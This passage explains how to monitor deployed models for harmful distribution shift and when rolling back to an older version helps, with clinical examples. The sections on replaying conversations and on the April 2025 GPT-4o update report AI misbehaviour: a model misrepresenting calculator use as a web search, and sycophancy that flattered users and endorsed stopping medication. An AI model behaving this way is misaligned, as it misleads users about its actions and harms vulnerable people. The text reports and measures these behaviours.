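In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference cases, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error, and a tolerance of 5 points. With those margins, a hospital model that used to be wrong 10% of the time would set off an alarm once L(t) passed 17.5%. If its error had jumped to 25% when monitoring began, then by the formula above the alarm would come after about 750 cases, or four days at 200 patients a day. If the error had only doubled to 20%, the alarm would take about 7,000 cases, or five weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that account for the variance of the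 errors, which would shorten the longer wait by perhaps a third.

A more cautious operator could demand evidence that the error is still acceptable and switch to a fallback whenever an upper bound on the error gets too high. But with few labelled cases, the upper bound is high even when the error is low. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that this rule can therefore trigger the fallback when the risk is at a safe level.

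People cannot easily tell by eye which changes do harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tested for a rise in error of 10 points. The test consistently detected such a rise only when the digit was moved within the frame, which to a person looks like the mildest of the distortions they tried. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

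### Why constant checking is safe

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which can be explained with a gambling example. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, can't borrow, and plays only fair games. The gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar under any strategy, including stopping on reaching $100. The chance of ever reaching $100 therefore can't exceed 1%, because otherwise that strategy would be worth more than a dollar on average. This limit covers every moment at once, so looking more often doesn't raise the risk.

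This way of building a confidence sequence assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the model's error. Each gambler bets on the incoming cases in a game that is fair if their value is the true one. When a gambler's wealth reaches 1/α, the program discards that gambler's value, and the remaining values form the interval. The program discards the true value with probability at most α.

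Controlling the average run length gives a weaker guarantee because it allows repeated false alarms, whereas the test above has a 5% chance of ever giving one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to convert their test into a detector with this weaker guarantee. The program starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ, so guaranteeing an average of 10,000 requires a δ of 0.01%.

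In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove that a detector with the stronger guarantee must take longer to detect a change after a longer quiet period, even if it has exact knowledge of the data before and after the change. The minimum delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, each tenfold increase in the quiet period adds roughly 110 cases to the delay.

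The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas can slow down far more than this. When the error may vary over time, they test its average since monitoring began, so a long good period dilutes a later bad one. Suppose the error is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average must pass 10% to raise an alarm, which takes another 10,000 cases even before any allowance for uncertainty. Shekhar and Ramdas avoid this by computing a second confidence sequence backwards from the latest case and raising an alarm when it no longer overlaps with the first. The delay then doesn't grow with the length of the good period, but they too control only the average run length.

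### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A conformal test martingale uses the same gambling argument to test whether the data have changed at all. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, like the wealth of someone playing fair games. The program scores how strange each new case is, for example by the gap between prediction and outcome, and then finds the share p of reference cases with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

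The gambler bets that they are not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the wealth after each case by

1 + b × (p − 0.5)

where b is −1, 0 or 1, chosen before the case arrives. With b = −1, a strange case with p = 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average over all values of p is 1, so the game is fair. If the model's errors grow, low values of p become more common and the wealth starts to climb. Fourteen cases in a row with p = 0.1 would take it from 1 to 111, past an alarm threshold of 100 that has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

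A martingale of this kind detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. WATCH is meant to correct this. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, and when this second martingale signals a change, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of case has become, and weights the reference data accordingly. If patients over 85 are now twice as common, each such patient in the reference data counts double. The values of p are then evenly spread again, as long as only the mix of patients has changed and the weights are right. The main martingale raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or if the new patients are so unlike the old ones that no weighting can match them.

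Comparing the two monitors also gives a rough idea of the cause. If both signal a change, it is probably due to an extreme covariate shift, such as a population much older than the one the model was trained on. If only the main monitor does, concept drift is more likely, for example because a new microbe has made sepsis more severe in children.

Prinster and colleagues tested the benign case on a survey of medical expenses, with 3,000 new cases and a covariate shift after the first 500. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted and raised none. On photographs with artificially altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm at the mild and middle levels but did at the most severe, where only 30% of the images were clean.

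They also compared how many cases WATCH and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed to detect concept drift, averaged over 200 runs:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
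| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the stronger guarantee. Most of that advantage disappeared under the weaker one, and the two methods were equally fast on bicycle hire. The dilution described above probably explains much of the difference, since restarting the test removes that dilution.

WATCH doesn't measure harm, though. If the share of patients over 85 grows and the model has always been poor with them, its average error rises, but the weighted reference contains more of the same poor predictions and no alarm follows. Conversely, a change in treatment that made outcomes easier to predict could set off an alarm, because the gambler can also bet on unusually high values of p. An engineer who cares about the number of wrong predictions would still need a test of the error. (Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their main theorem,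 which had lacked an assumption. They report that the experiments are unaffected.)

### Reference data that absorb the shift

Ordinary conformal martingales add each new case to the reference data. After a shift, shifted cases accumulate in that data, so later ones look normal and the evidence of the shift weakens. The problem is worst when the shift comes early, while the reference data is still small.

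*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference fixed instead. But a fixed sample differs a little from the population by chance, and a gambler could grow rich on that difference even though nothing has changed. The method therefore deducts an amount from every bet in proportion to the uncertainty about the reference. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, a bet makes money only if the average rank of new cases moves more than about 4 percentage points from the middle.

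The tax also slowly drains the gambler's wealth before a shift, and the gambler has to win back the loss afterward. When Liu and colleagues tested the method of Shaer and colleagues on simulated data, its median delay was 24 cases for an immediate shift and 216 for one that came after 4,000 unchanged cases. Their own method, from October 2026, divides the initial dollar among many gamblers, one starting at each case. Each holds cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the shift has paid no tax. After the same 4,000 cases, the new method caught 90% of shifts within 72 cases, compared with 245 for the older one. On photographs, with a reference of 1,000 images and a shift after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the older one.

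In both of these methods, the gambler bets on whether scores have moved up or down. If very low and very high scores become more common together, the gains and losses cancel. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) adds a second gambler who bets on the scores' distance from the middle. This detects such shifts, which the method of Shaer and colleagues almost never does. Kuang and Xia also prove that a fixed reference sample caps the chance of detection for any test that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution, so waiting longer can't make up for a small reference sample.

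### Late, missing and scarce outcomes

Outcomes that arrive late and in batches delay the alarm, but they leave the false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas intact. The engineer must make sure that the label delay doesn't depend on the outcome. The hospital learns of a transfer to intensive care within minutes but needs the full 24 hours to know that a patient was not transferred. If the program counted outcomes as they came in, the newest data would contain too many transfers, so it should wait until the 24 hours are over for every patient it counts.

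In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) detect harmful changes without needing new outcomes. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from its inputs. Using labelled data, they choose a cutoff for the predicted error so that most flagged cases really do have a high error. Once the first model is in use, they track the share of cases flagged. Suppose the second model initially flags 10% of patients, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it later flags 16%, and wrong flags are still at most 2% of all patients, then at least 14% of patients have a high error.

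The false-alarm guarantee depends on the condition on wrong flags, which nobody can check without outcomes. In the experiments, the condition held for about half of the shifts, and in the rest it was often missed by less than 1 percentage point. Even a small excess could eventually cause a false alarm, because the statistical margins shrink as cases accumulate, so a tolerance of one or two percentage points seems wise.

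On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted errors directly into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The detection rates are not strictly comparable because each method had its own definition of harm. Based on true outcomes, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful under one definition and 1,218 under the other. On US census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and applied to other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

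Like PSI and KS, this test misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the high-flow oxygen example. Any quantity computed from the inputs alone, including the share of flagged patients, then keeps its old distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this in two simulated settings, where every label-free measure changed by exactly zero. Missing such drift doesn't violate the guarantee of Amoukou and colleagues, which limits only false alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that fraudsters can exploit this weakness by changing their methods while keeping the overall pattern of transactions the same.

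A small number of current outcomes removes the blind spot. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with labels that another model supplies. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = (model-judged error on unlabelled cases) + (true error − model-judged error, both on labelled cases)

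Suppose a language model grades 5,000 of a service's answers each week and marks 8% as wrong. People check another 200, chosen at random. They mark 13% of these as wrong and the grader marks 7%, so the estimated error rate is 8 + (13 − 7) = 14%. This estimate is right on average even if the grader is poor, and a good grader makes it more precise than the 200 checks alone. If the meaning of a correct answer changes and the grader misses it, the gap between the human and grader figures corrects the estimate. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that offers monitors of this kind for weekly batches. The monitors' false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, and each batch needs enough human labels for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed.

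## Finding out whether the model or the world changed

The engineer can test the error rate to find out whether the hospital's model is wrong about patients more often than it used to be. This doesn't show whether last month's version would do better, because that version no longer makes predictions. To find that out, the engineer can run the old version on data from today's patients.

### Splitting the rise in error

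Write E(old, then) for the old version's error rate while it was in service, E(new, today) for the current version's error rate now, and E(old, today) for the error rate the old version would have now. Adding and subtracting E(old, today) gives

E(new, today) − E(old, then) = [E(new, today) − E(old, today)] + [E(old, today) − E(old, then)]

The first bracket is the version effect and the second is the world effect. After a rollback, the error rate is E(old, today), so a rollback removes the version effect but not the world effect.

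Suppose the error rate was 8% with version 6 and is now 14% with version 7. If version 6 gets 12% of today's patients wrong, a rollback recovers 2 of the 6 points. If it gets 17% wrong, a rollback adds 3 points, even though version 6 has by far the better record. The last row below is a case that no error monitor would catch:

| Version 6, then | Version 6, today | Version 7, today | Version effect | World effect | Result of a rollback |
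| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 12% | 14% | +2 points | +4 points | error falls to 12% |
| 8% | 17% | 14% | −3 points | +9 points | error rises to 17% |
| 8% | 5% | 8% | +3 points | −3 points | error falls to 5% |

In that last case the patients have become easier to predict, perhaps because flu season ended, and this hides the damage version 7 did. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which attributes changes in performance to particular shifts in the data, notes that some shifts improve a model's performance.

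The choice is between 14% and whatever version 6 would score now. The 8% explains why people are alarmed, but it doesn't affect that choice.

A common mistake is to compare the two versions on an old test set. Version 7 might get 11% of January's patients wrong and version 6 only 8%, yet on today's patients version 7 might be better, with 14% wrong against 17%. *TRACE* (2026) studies this kind of comparison and warns that retraining on shifted inputs can change a model's performance on old data unpredictably, even if the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed. The comparison is useful to an operator who expects the old conditions to return, but it does not show which version is better under current conditions.

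If most of the rise is a world effect, the engineer needs to know what kind. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a way to split the rise into two parts for a single fixed model. Its example is an employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland. The method takes the kinds of people found in both states and compares the model's error in each state on the same mix of them. A difference there means that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The rest of the rise comes from the different mix of people in each state. At the hospital, a rise among familiar kinds of patients would suggest a change in treatment, while a rise due to unfamiliar patients would be a reason to collect more data about them.

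### Running both versions on the same patients

Finding E(old, today) takes a replay, in which the engineer runs both versions on the same recorded inputs:

1. Draw a random sample of recent patients whose 24 hours are over, with one prediction per patient. Leave out anyone whose data went into training version 7, since it would look too good on them.
2. Retrieve the raw records as they stood at the moment of prediction. Laboratory results that arrived later could give away the outcome.
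3. Run each version with its own preprocessing and threshold.
4. Check that version 7's scores match the ones it gave on the ward. If they don't, the replay differs from the live system in some way, and version 6's scores are suspect too.
5. Count the patients on whom the versions disagree, first for everyone and then by subgroup.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every patient whom both versions get right or both get wrong. Let f be the number of patients whom version 6 gets right and version 7 gets wrong (the fixes a rollback would bring), b the number for whom the reverse holds (the breaks), and N the size of the sample. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets out, the difference in accuracy is

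(f − b) / N

If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a fix as a break. Suppose the engineer finds 90 fixes and 50 breaks among 2,000 patients. The difference is 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. By chance, 140 coin tosses would split this unevenly only about once in 1,000 attempts. Treating the error rates of 14% and 12% as if they came from two separate groups of 2,000 patients would give far weaker evidence, since chance alone would then produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100.

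A single day's patients would be too few. With 200 patients and the same proportions, there would be 9 fixes and 5 breaks. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 42% of the time.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided form of the test for checking whether optimising a language model has made it worse. This form is more sensitive because it tests only for deterioration. For a rollback, the two-sided form seems better because the old version may be the worse one.

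McNemar's test also counts a missed patient and a false alarm as one error each. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, last month's version made fewer errors but missed 3 more patients. The engineer should count fixes and breaks separately for patients who went to intensive care and patients who didn't. A lower error rate also doesn't show whether the old version's probabilities are right for today's patients, which needs a separate test.

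A rollback can lower the error rate for some patients and raise it for others. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 patients are over 85, and a rollback would bring 20 fixes and 30 breaks among them. Their error rate would rise by 2 points, while everyone else's would fall by 3.3 points. A split as uneven as 20 to 30 would occur by chance about one time in five, so the engineer should draw a larger sample of these patients before concluding that the rollback would hurt them. With a dozen subgroups, one or two such splits will probably appear even if the versions are equally good for everyone.

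### Replaying conversations

No later outcome shows whether a language model's answer was right, so someone has to grade its answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this before a release. OpenAI takes real conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the candidate model write the next reply, and uses another model to grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Using an older model as the candidate would test a rollback.

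OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Small changes were much harder to predict. For the nine kinds of misbehaviour whose rate barely changed with GPT-5.4, the previous model's rate was usually a more accurate prediction than the replay's.

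The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared these answers with its original ones. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live system. The change in the mix of conversations alone would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

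An engineer considering a rollback should therefore replay both versions rather than compare the old version's replayed answers with the current version's live ones. Differences between the replay and the live system then affect both versions, so much of the error may cancel. Some error will remain if the versions use tools differently. A replay on separate test machines can also miss faults in the live servers, such as those that made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers in 2025.

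Comparing the weeks before and after a release is a poor substitute for a replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because system prompts changed during the deployments.

Old scores are no substitute either if the model is hosted. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, compared its own test results from early October with the benchmark makers' results from mid-August. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, but GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed. A customer who used the August scores to choose between the two could have picked the wrong model.

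### Where replay misleads

Replay works best when the outcome would have been the same whichever version was running. This is nearly true for weather forecasts but often false for models that affect decisions.

Lending is the clearest exception, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the current model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and the old one would also have approved 700, of whom 600 are the same people. Nobody knows whether the other 100 would have repaid. The old version would have made only 600 of the 700 loans with known outcomes, so its measured losses can't exceed the current version's, even if all of the missing 100 would have defaulted. The bank can fill the gap by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it approves one in fifty, each one counts as fifty in the comparison.

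The hospital sees every patient's outcome, but its nurses act on the list and can change those outcomes. Suppose version 7 flags 100 patients whom version 6 would not, and 30 of them would go to intensive care if nobody did anything. Early treatment keeps 10 of the 30 on the ward. Replay then counts 80 false alarms against version 7 instead of 70, and it credits version 6 with 10 correct predictions for patients it would have missed. The bias can also favor version 7. If doctors sometimes transfer a patient because the model flagged them, the transfer makes the prediction come true.

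A canary avoids both problems. The hospital could give a few randomly chosen wards the list from version 6 and compare how patients fare, rather than how well each list matches the records. This takes longer than a replay and exposes real patients to the worse version, so it makes most sense after a replay gives a close or doubtful result.

Each reply in a conversation also influences what the user writes next, so replaying an old model on a conversation that a newer one has led for twenty turns puts it in a situation it might never have created. If the newer model has spent those turns agreeing that the user is a prophet, the old model's next reply may be worse than anything it would have written in a conversation of its own. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful gain from simulating more. That result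 is reassuring for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they track, but less so for harms that build up over weeks of chatting.

OpenAI also does not expect its method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### The GPT-4o reversal of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users. This is about as clear a case as one can find of a new model version causing a change in behaviour, because the same people used the service from one day to the next and the behaviour changed when the model did.

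OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For this update, the company combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, notes that the system prompt changed along with the weights.

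*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the update and tested a handful on some users. People preferred the replies of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone felt that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. But HH did well on the standard evaluations, and none of those required for a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

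OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained immediately. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of the model praising an absurd business idea and endorsing one user's decision to stop taking medication. The company patched the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday 28 April.

The trial on users before the release compared the two versions fairly, on the same population in the same weeks, but it failed because of what it measured. HH got better thumbs-up ratings and more return visits than its predecessor, but it was also more sycophantic. A replay with the same measures would presumably have favoured HH too, however carefully OpenAI had run it. The identity above holds for any measure of error, but an engineer who picks the wrong measure will get the wrong sign for the version effect.

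The rollback removed only what HH had added. It restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was public for only a few days, and the article describes harm throughout the spring and summer, so most of these cases probably involved other versions.

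OpenAI was already testing further fixes when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Fortune (2025) that a full remedy would require changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. But its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that prompts have less effect than further training, and for GPT-5 the company used a sycophancy score as a reward signal. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. That GPT-4o was the August 2025 version, which may differ from the one restored in April, so the figures only roughly indicate how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. *LLM Spirals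 of Delusion* still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn from GPT-5 in the chat interface.

Outsiders can't measure how much of the sycophancy was due to HH. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI's most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, before either update. The study also describes a second return to an older model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it because users objected. By OpenAI's own scores, GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

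### Rolling back because the inputs changed

SE-ML's *Enable Automatic Roll Backs for Production Models* is one of 46 entries in a list of best practices for machine-learning engineers. It recommends that a model performing poorly because of changes in the input data or undetected skew be "rolled back to an earlier, better performing version".

Advice to roll back to an earlier version that performed better can do harm if the engineer relies on past results. Version 6, for example, might have had an error rate of 8% last month but have one of 17% today. If the earlier version performs better on today's data, the advice is sound but incomplete, because someone has to replay that data through the earlier version to find out. A change in the inputs is itself a reason to doubt the older version, which usually learned from data even less like today's.

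There are still circumstances in which the advice holds:

- The new version learned from bad data, such as a month of creatinine values in the wrong units. Version 6 should do better once the units are right again.
- The new version depends on an input that has failed. If version 7 uses creatinine heavily and version 6 hardly at all, going back reduces the harm while the laboratory repairs the feed.
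- Old conditions have returned. A version trained on last winter's patients may suit this winter's better than one trained over the summer.
- The release itself introduced the skew, for instance through preprocessing that doesn't match the code used in training. Going back then works only if the old preprocessing comes back too.

In the first and third cases, version 6 may be worse on the day of the alarm but better a week later, after the units are corrected or the flu arrives. The engineer should therefore replay both versions on inputs like those expected next, such as last winter's records or this month's with the units corrected.

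## Testing whether the older model fits today's population

Even if version 6 makes fewer errors than version 7 in a replay, the engineer still has to check whether version 6's probabilities are accurate for today's patients. A good AUROC doesn't show that they are, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, and multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

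### Correcting the odds

Let π be the share of patients who had the outcome in version 6's training data, and π′ the share today. By Bayes' rule, the old odds for a patient with inputs X are

P(Y = 1 given X) / P(Y = 0 given X) = [P(X given Y = 1) / P(X given Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift, patients with each outcome look the way they did before, so the first bracket on the right stays the same. Today's odds have the same first bracket and π′ in place of π. Dividing one equation by the other gives

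today's odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the share of inpatients who go to intensive care falls from 10% to 4%. The multiplier is (0.04/0.96)/(0.10/0.90) = 0.375. A patient whom version 6 scores at 30% has old odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. Today's odds are 0.161, which is a risk of 13.8%. The restored model puts this patient on the nurses' list, although the hospital meant to act only above 20%. Other scores shrink by the same rule:

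| Version 6's score | True risk today |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 36.0% |
| 80% | 60.0% |

Everyone with a score between 20% and 40% is on the list needlessly. Raising the threshold to 40% would fix the list, but a doctor who reads the printed probability would still see 30% for a patient whose actual risk is 14%.

The engineer can estimate π′ by counting recent outcomes or, if outcomes take months to arrive, from the share of patients the model flags. Suppose version 6 has always flagged 60% of the patients who have the outcome and 5% of those who don't. Label shift doesn't change either rate. If version 6 now flags 7.2% of all patients, then 0.60 × π′ + 0.05 × (1 − π′) = 0.072, and π′ is 4%. This estimate is wrong if the change isn't label shift, and the engineer can't rule that out from the inputs alone.

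*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes such a correction in a study of children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Dangerously enlarged coronary arteries occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another, so the odds differed by a factor of about 4.4. The researchers changed only the model's intercept, the constant that raises or lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

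### The same fall with other causes

The share of patients who go to intensive care could also fall from 10% to 4% because a new ward fills with healthy people having knee operations. This is covariate shift, so a patient scored at 30% still has a 30% risk. Applying the label-shift correction here would cut the score to 14% and wrongly take that patient off the list. Version 6's probabilities need no correction unless its training data included too few knee patients. In that case, the fix is to collect their outcomes and retrain, because a general adjustment of the scores can't make up for missing data about one group.

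The average score helps to tell these two situations apart. With the knee patients, version 6's average prediction falls to 4% along with the outcomes. With label shift, it falls too little. For example, if version 6 gives an average score of 40% to patients who have the outcome and 6.7% to the rest, its overall average is 10% when 10% of patients have the outcome. When 4% do, the average is 8%, twice the observed rate.

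Concept drift can change the risk associated with some inputs but not others. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found this in the logistic EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. The extra risk of an urgent operation was fairly stable over time, while weak pumping by the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta became less dangerous than the formula predicted. Lowering everyone's odds by one factor could correct the average, but it would underestimate the risk for patients having urgent operations and still overestimate it for those with weak hearts. Correcting both errors requires re-estimating the separate weights, which takes far more data than estimating a single correction.

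### Heart surgery and kidney injury

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the EuroSCORE's performance changed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mortality predicted by the formula rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

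The predictions rose because patients were older and sicker by the formula's own inputs. Deaths fell anyway, so surgery had become safer for patients with the same inputs. Covariate shift and a change in the relation between inputs and outcome therefore occurred together, with opposite effects on mortality. By 2011, a hospital with average results would have appeared to save nearly two thirds of the patients the formula predicted would die.

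EuroSCORE II replaced the original model in 2012. It also overestimated deaths in Dutch hospitals, according to *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths, measured over successive three-month periods, ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. Depending on the quarter, a single check could have found predicted deaths close to accurate or twice as high as the observed number. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* mentions that a EuroSCORE 3 now exists to update the probabilities again.

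Sharon Davis and colleagues report a cleaner experiment in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They trained seven models on the same 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and applied them, unchanged, to admissions over the next nine years. All seven still ranked patients by risk about as well, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but they overestimated that risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period.

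If that had been pure label shift and the models had started out well calibrated, all of them would have been wrong by the same factor of 0.79 in the odds. A score of 20% from any of them would have meant a risk of 16.5%. Instead, overprediction kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues connect this divergence with changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis also studied models for death within 30 days of admission. Those based on random forests and neural networks were again less sensitive, this time to changes in the mix of patients. Two stored versions of the same age can therefore fit today's population quite differently if they use different algorithms.

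More recent work finds the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applies a model of severe tooth loss, trained on a 2016 US health survey, to later rounds of the survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of observed to predicted cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79. No clinic was using the model, so its own predictions can't have caused the change.

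A model version usually reflects an older population than its release date suggests. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year training period, the model matches the middle of that period. A version released today would be about two and a half years out of date. If the hospital retrains every month on the last five years of data, going back one version moves that midpoint back by only a month, so the rollback would hardly change how well the model fits today's population.

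### A sepsis model during and after the pandemic

The sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan paused in April 2020 came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* counts the model's alerts in four health systems relative to the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 patient. The model flagged 9% of inpatients a day three weeks before that date and 21% three weeks after it. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

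Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise in alerts. Even if none of the missing patients had ever set off an alert, the earlier 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients, and the actual figure was 21%. The rest must have come from new or sicker patients, and many of those alerts may have been right. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model had become miscalibrated or the wards had become more dangerous. Rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped with COVID-19 patients, because no version had been trained on them, though pausing the alerts did relieve the nurses.

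*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to testing a rollback. It followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems after they had moved to the model's second version, while the first version kept running silently on the same patients. The first version performed worse at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the second.

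The comparison probably makes the new version look somewhat better than it is. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert from the new version could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues reply that the sepsis rate stayed at its earlier level after the switch, so the effect can't have been very large. Each site had also tuned the new version on its own past patients, and returning to the old version would have undone that tuning.

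Recalibration couldn't fix the first version, because the fault was in how it ranked patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that it also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in 2023. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases over a six-hour window, and the typical alert came no earlier than the sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

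Thresholds don't carry over between sites either. To catch 60% of cases with the same second version of the model, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. A hospital that restores an older model but keeps the newer model's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it intended.

### Frozen models compared with updated ones

The evidence so far suggests that older models overpredict. Newer ones aren't necessarily better, because an update can introduce new errors.

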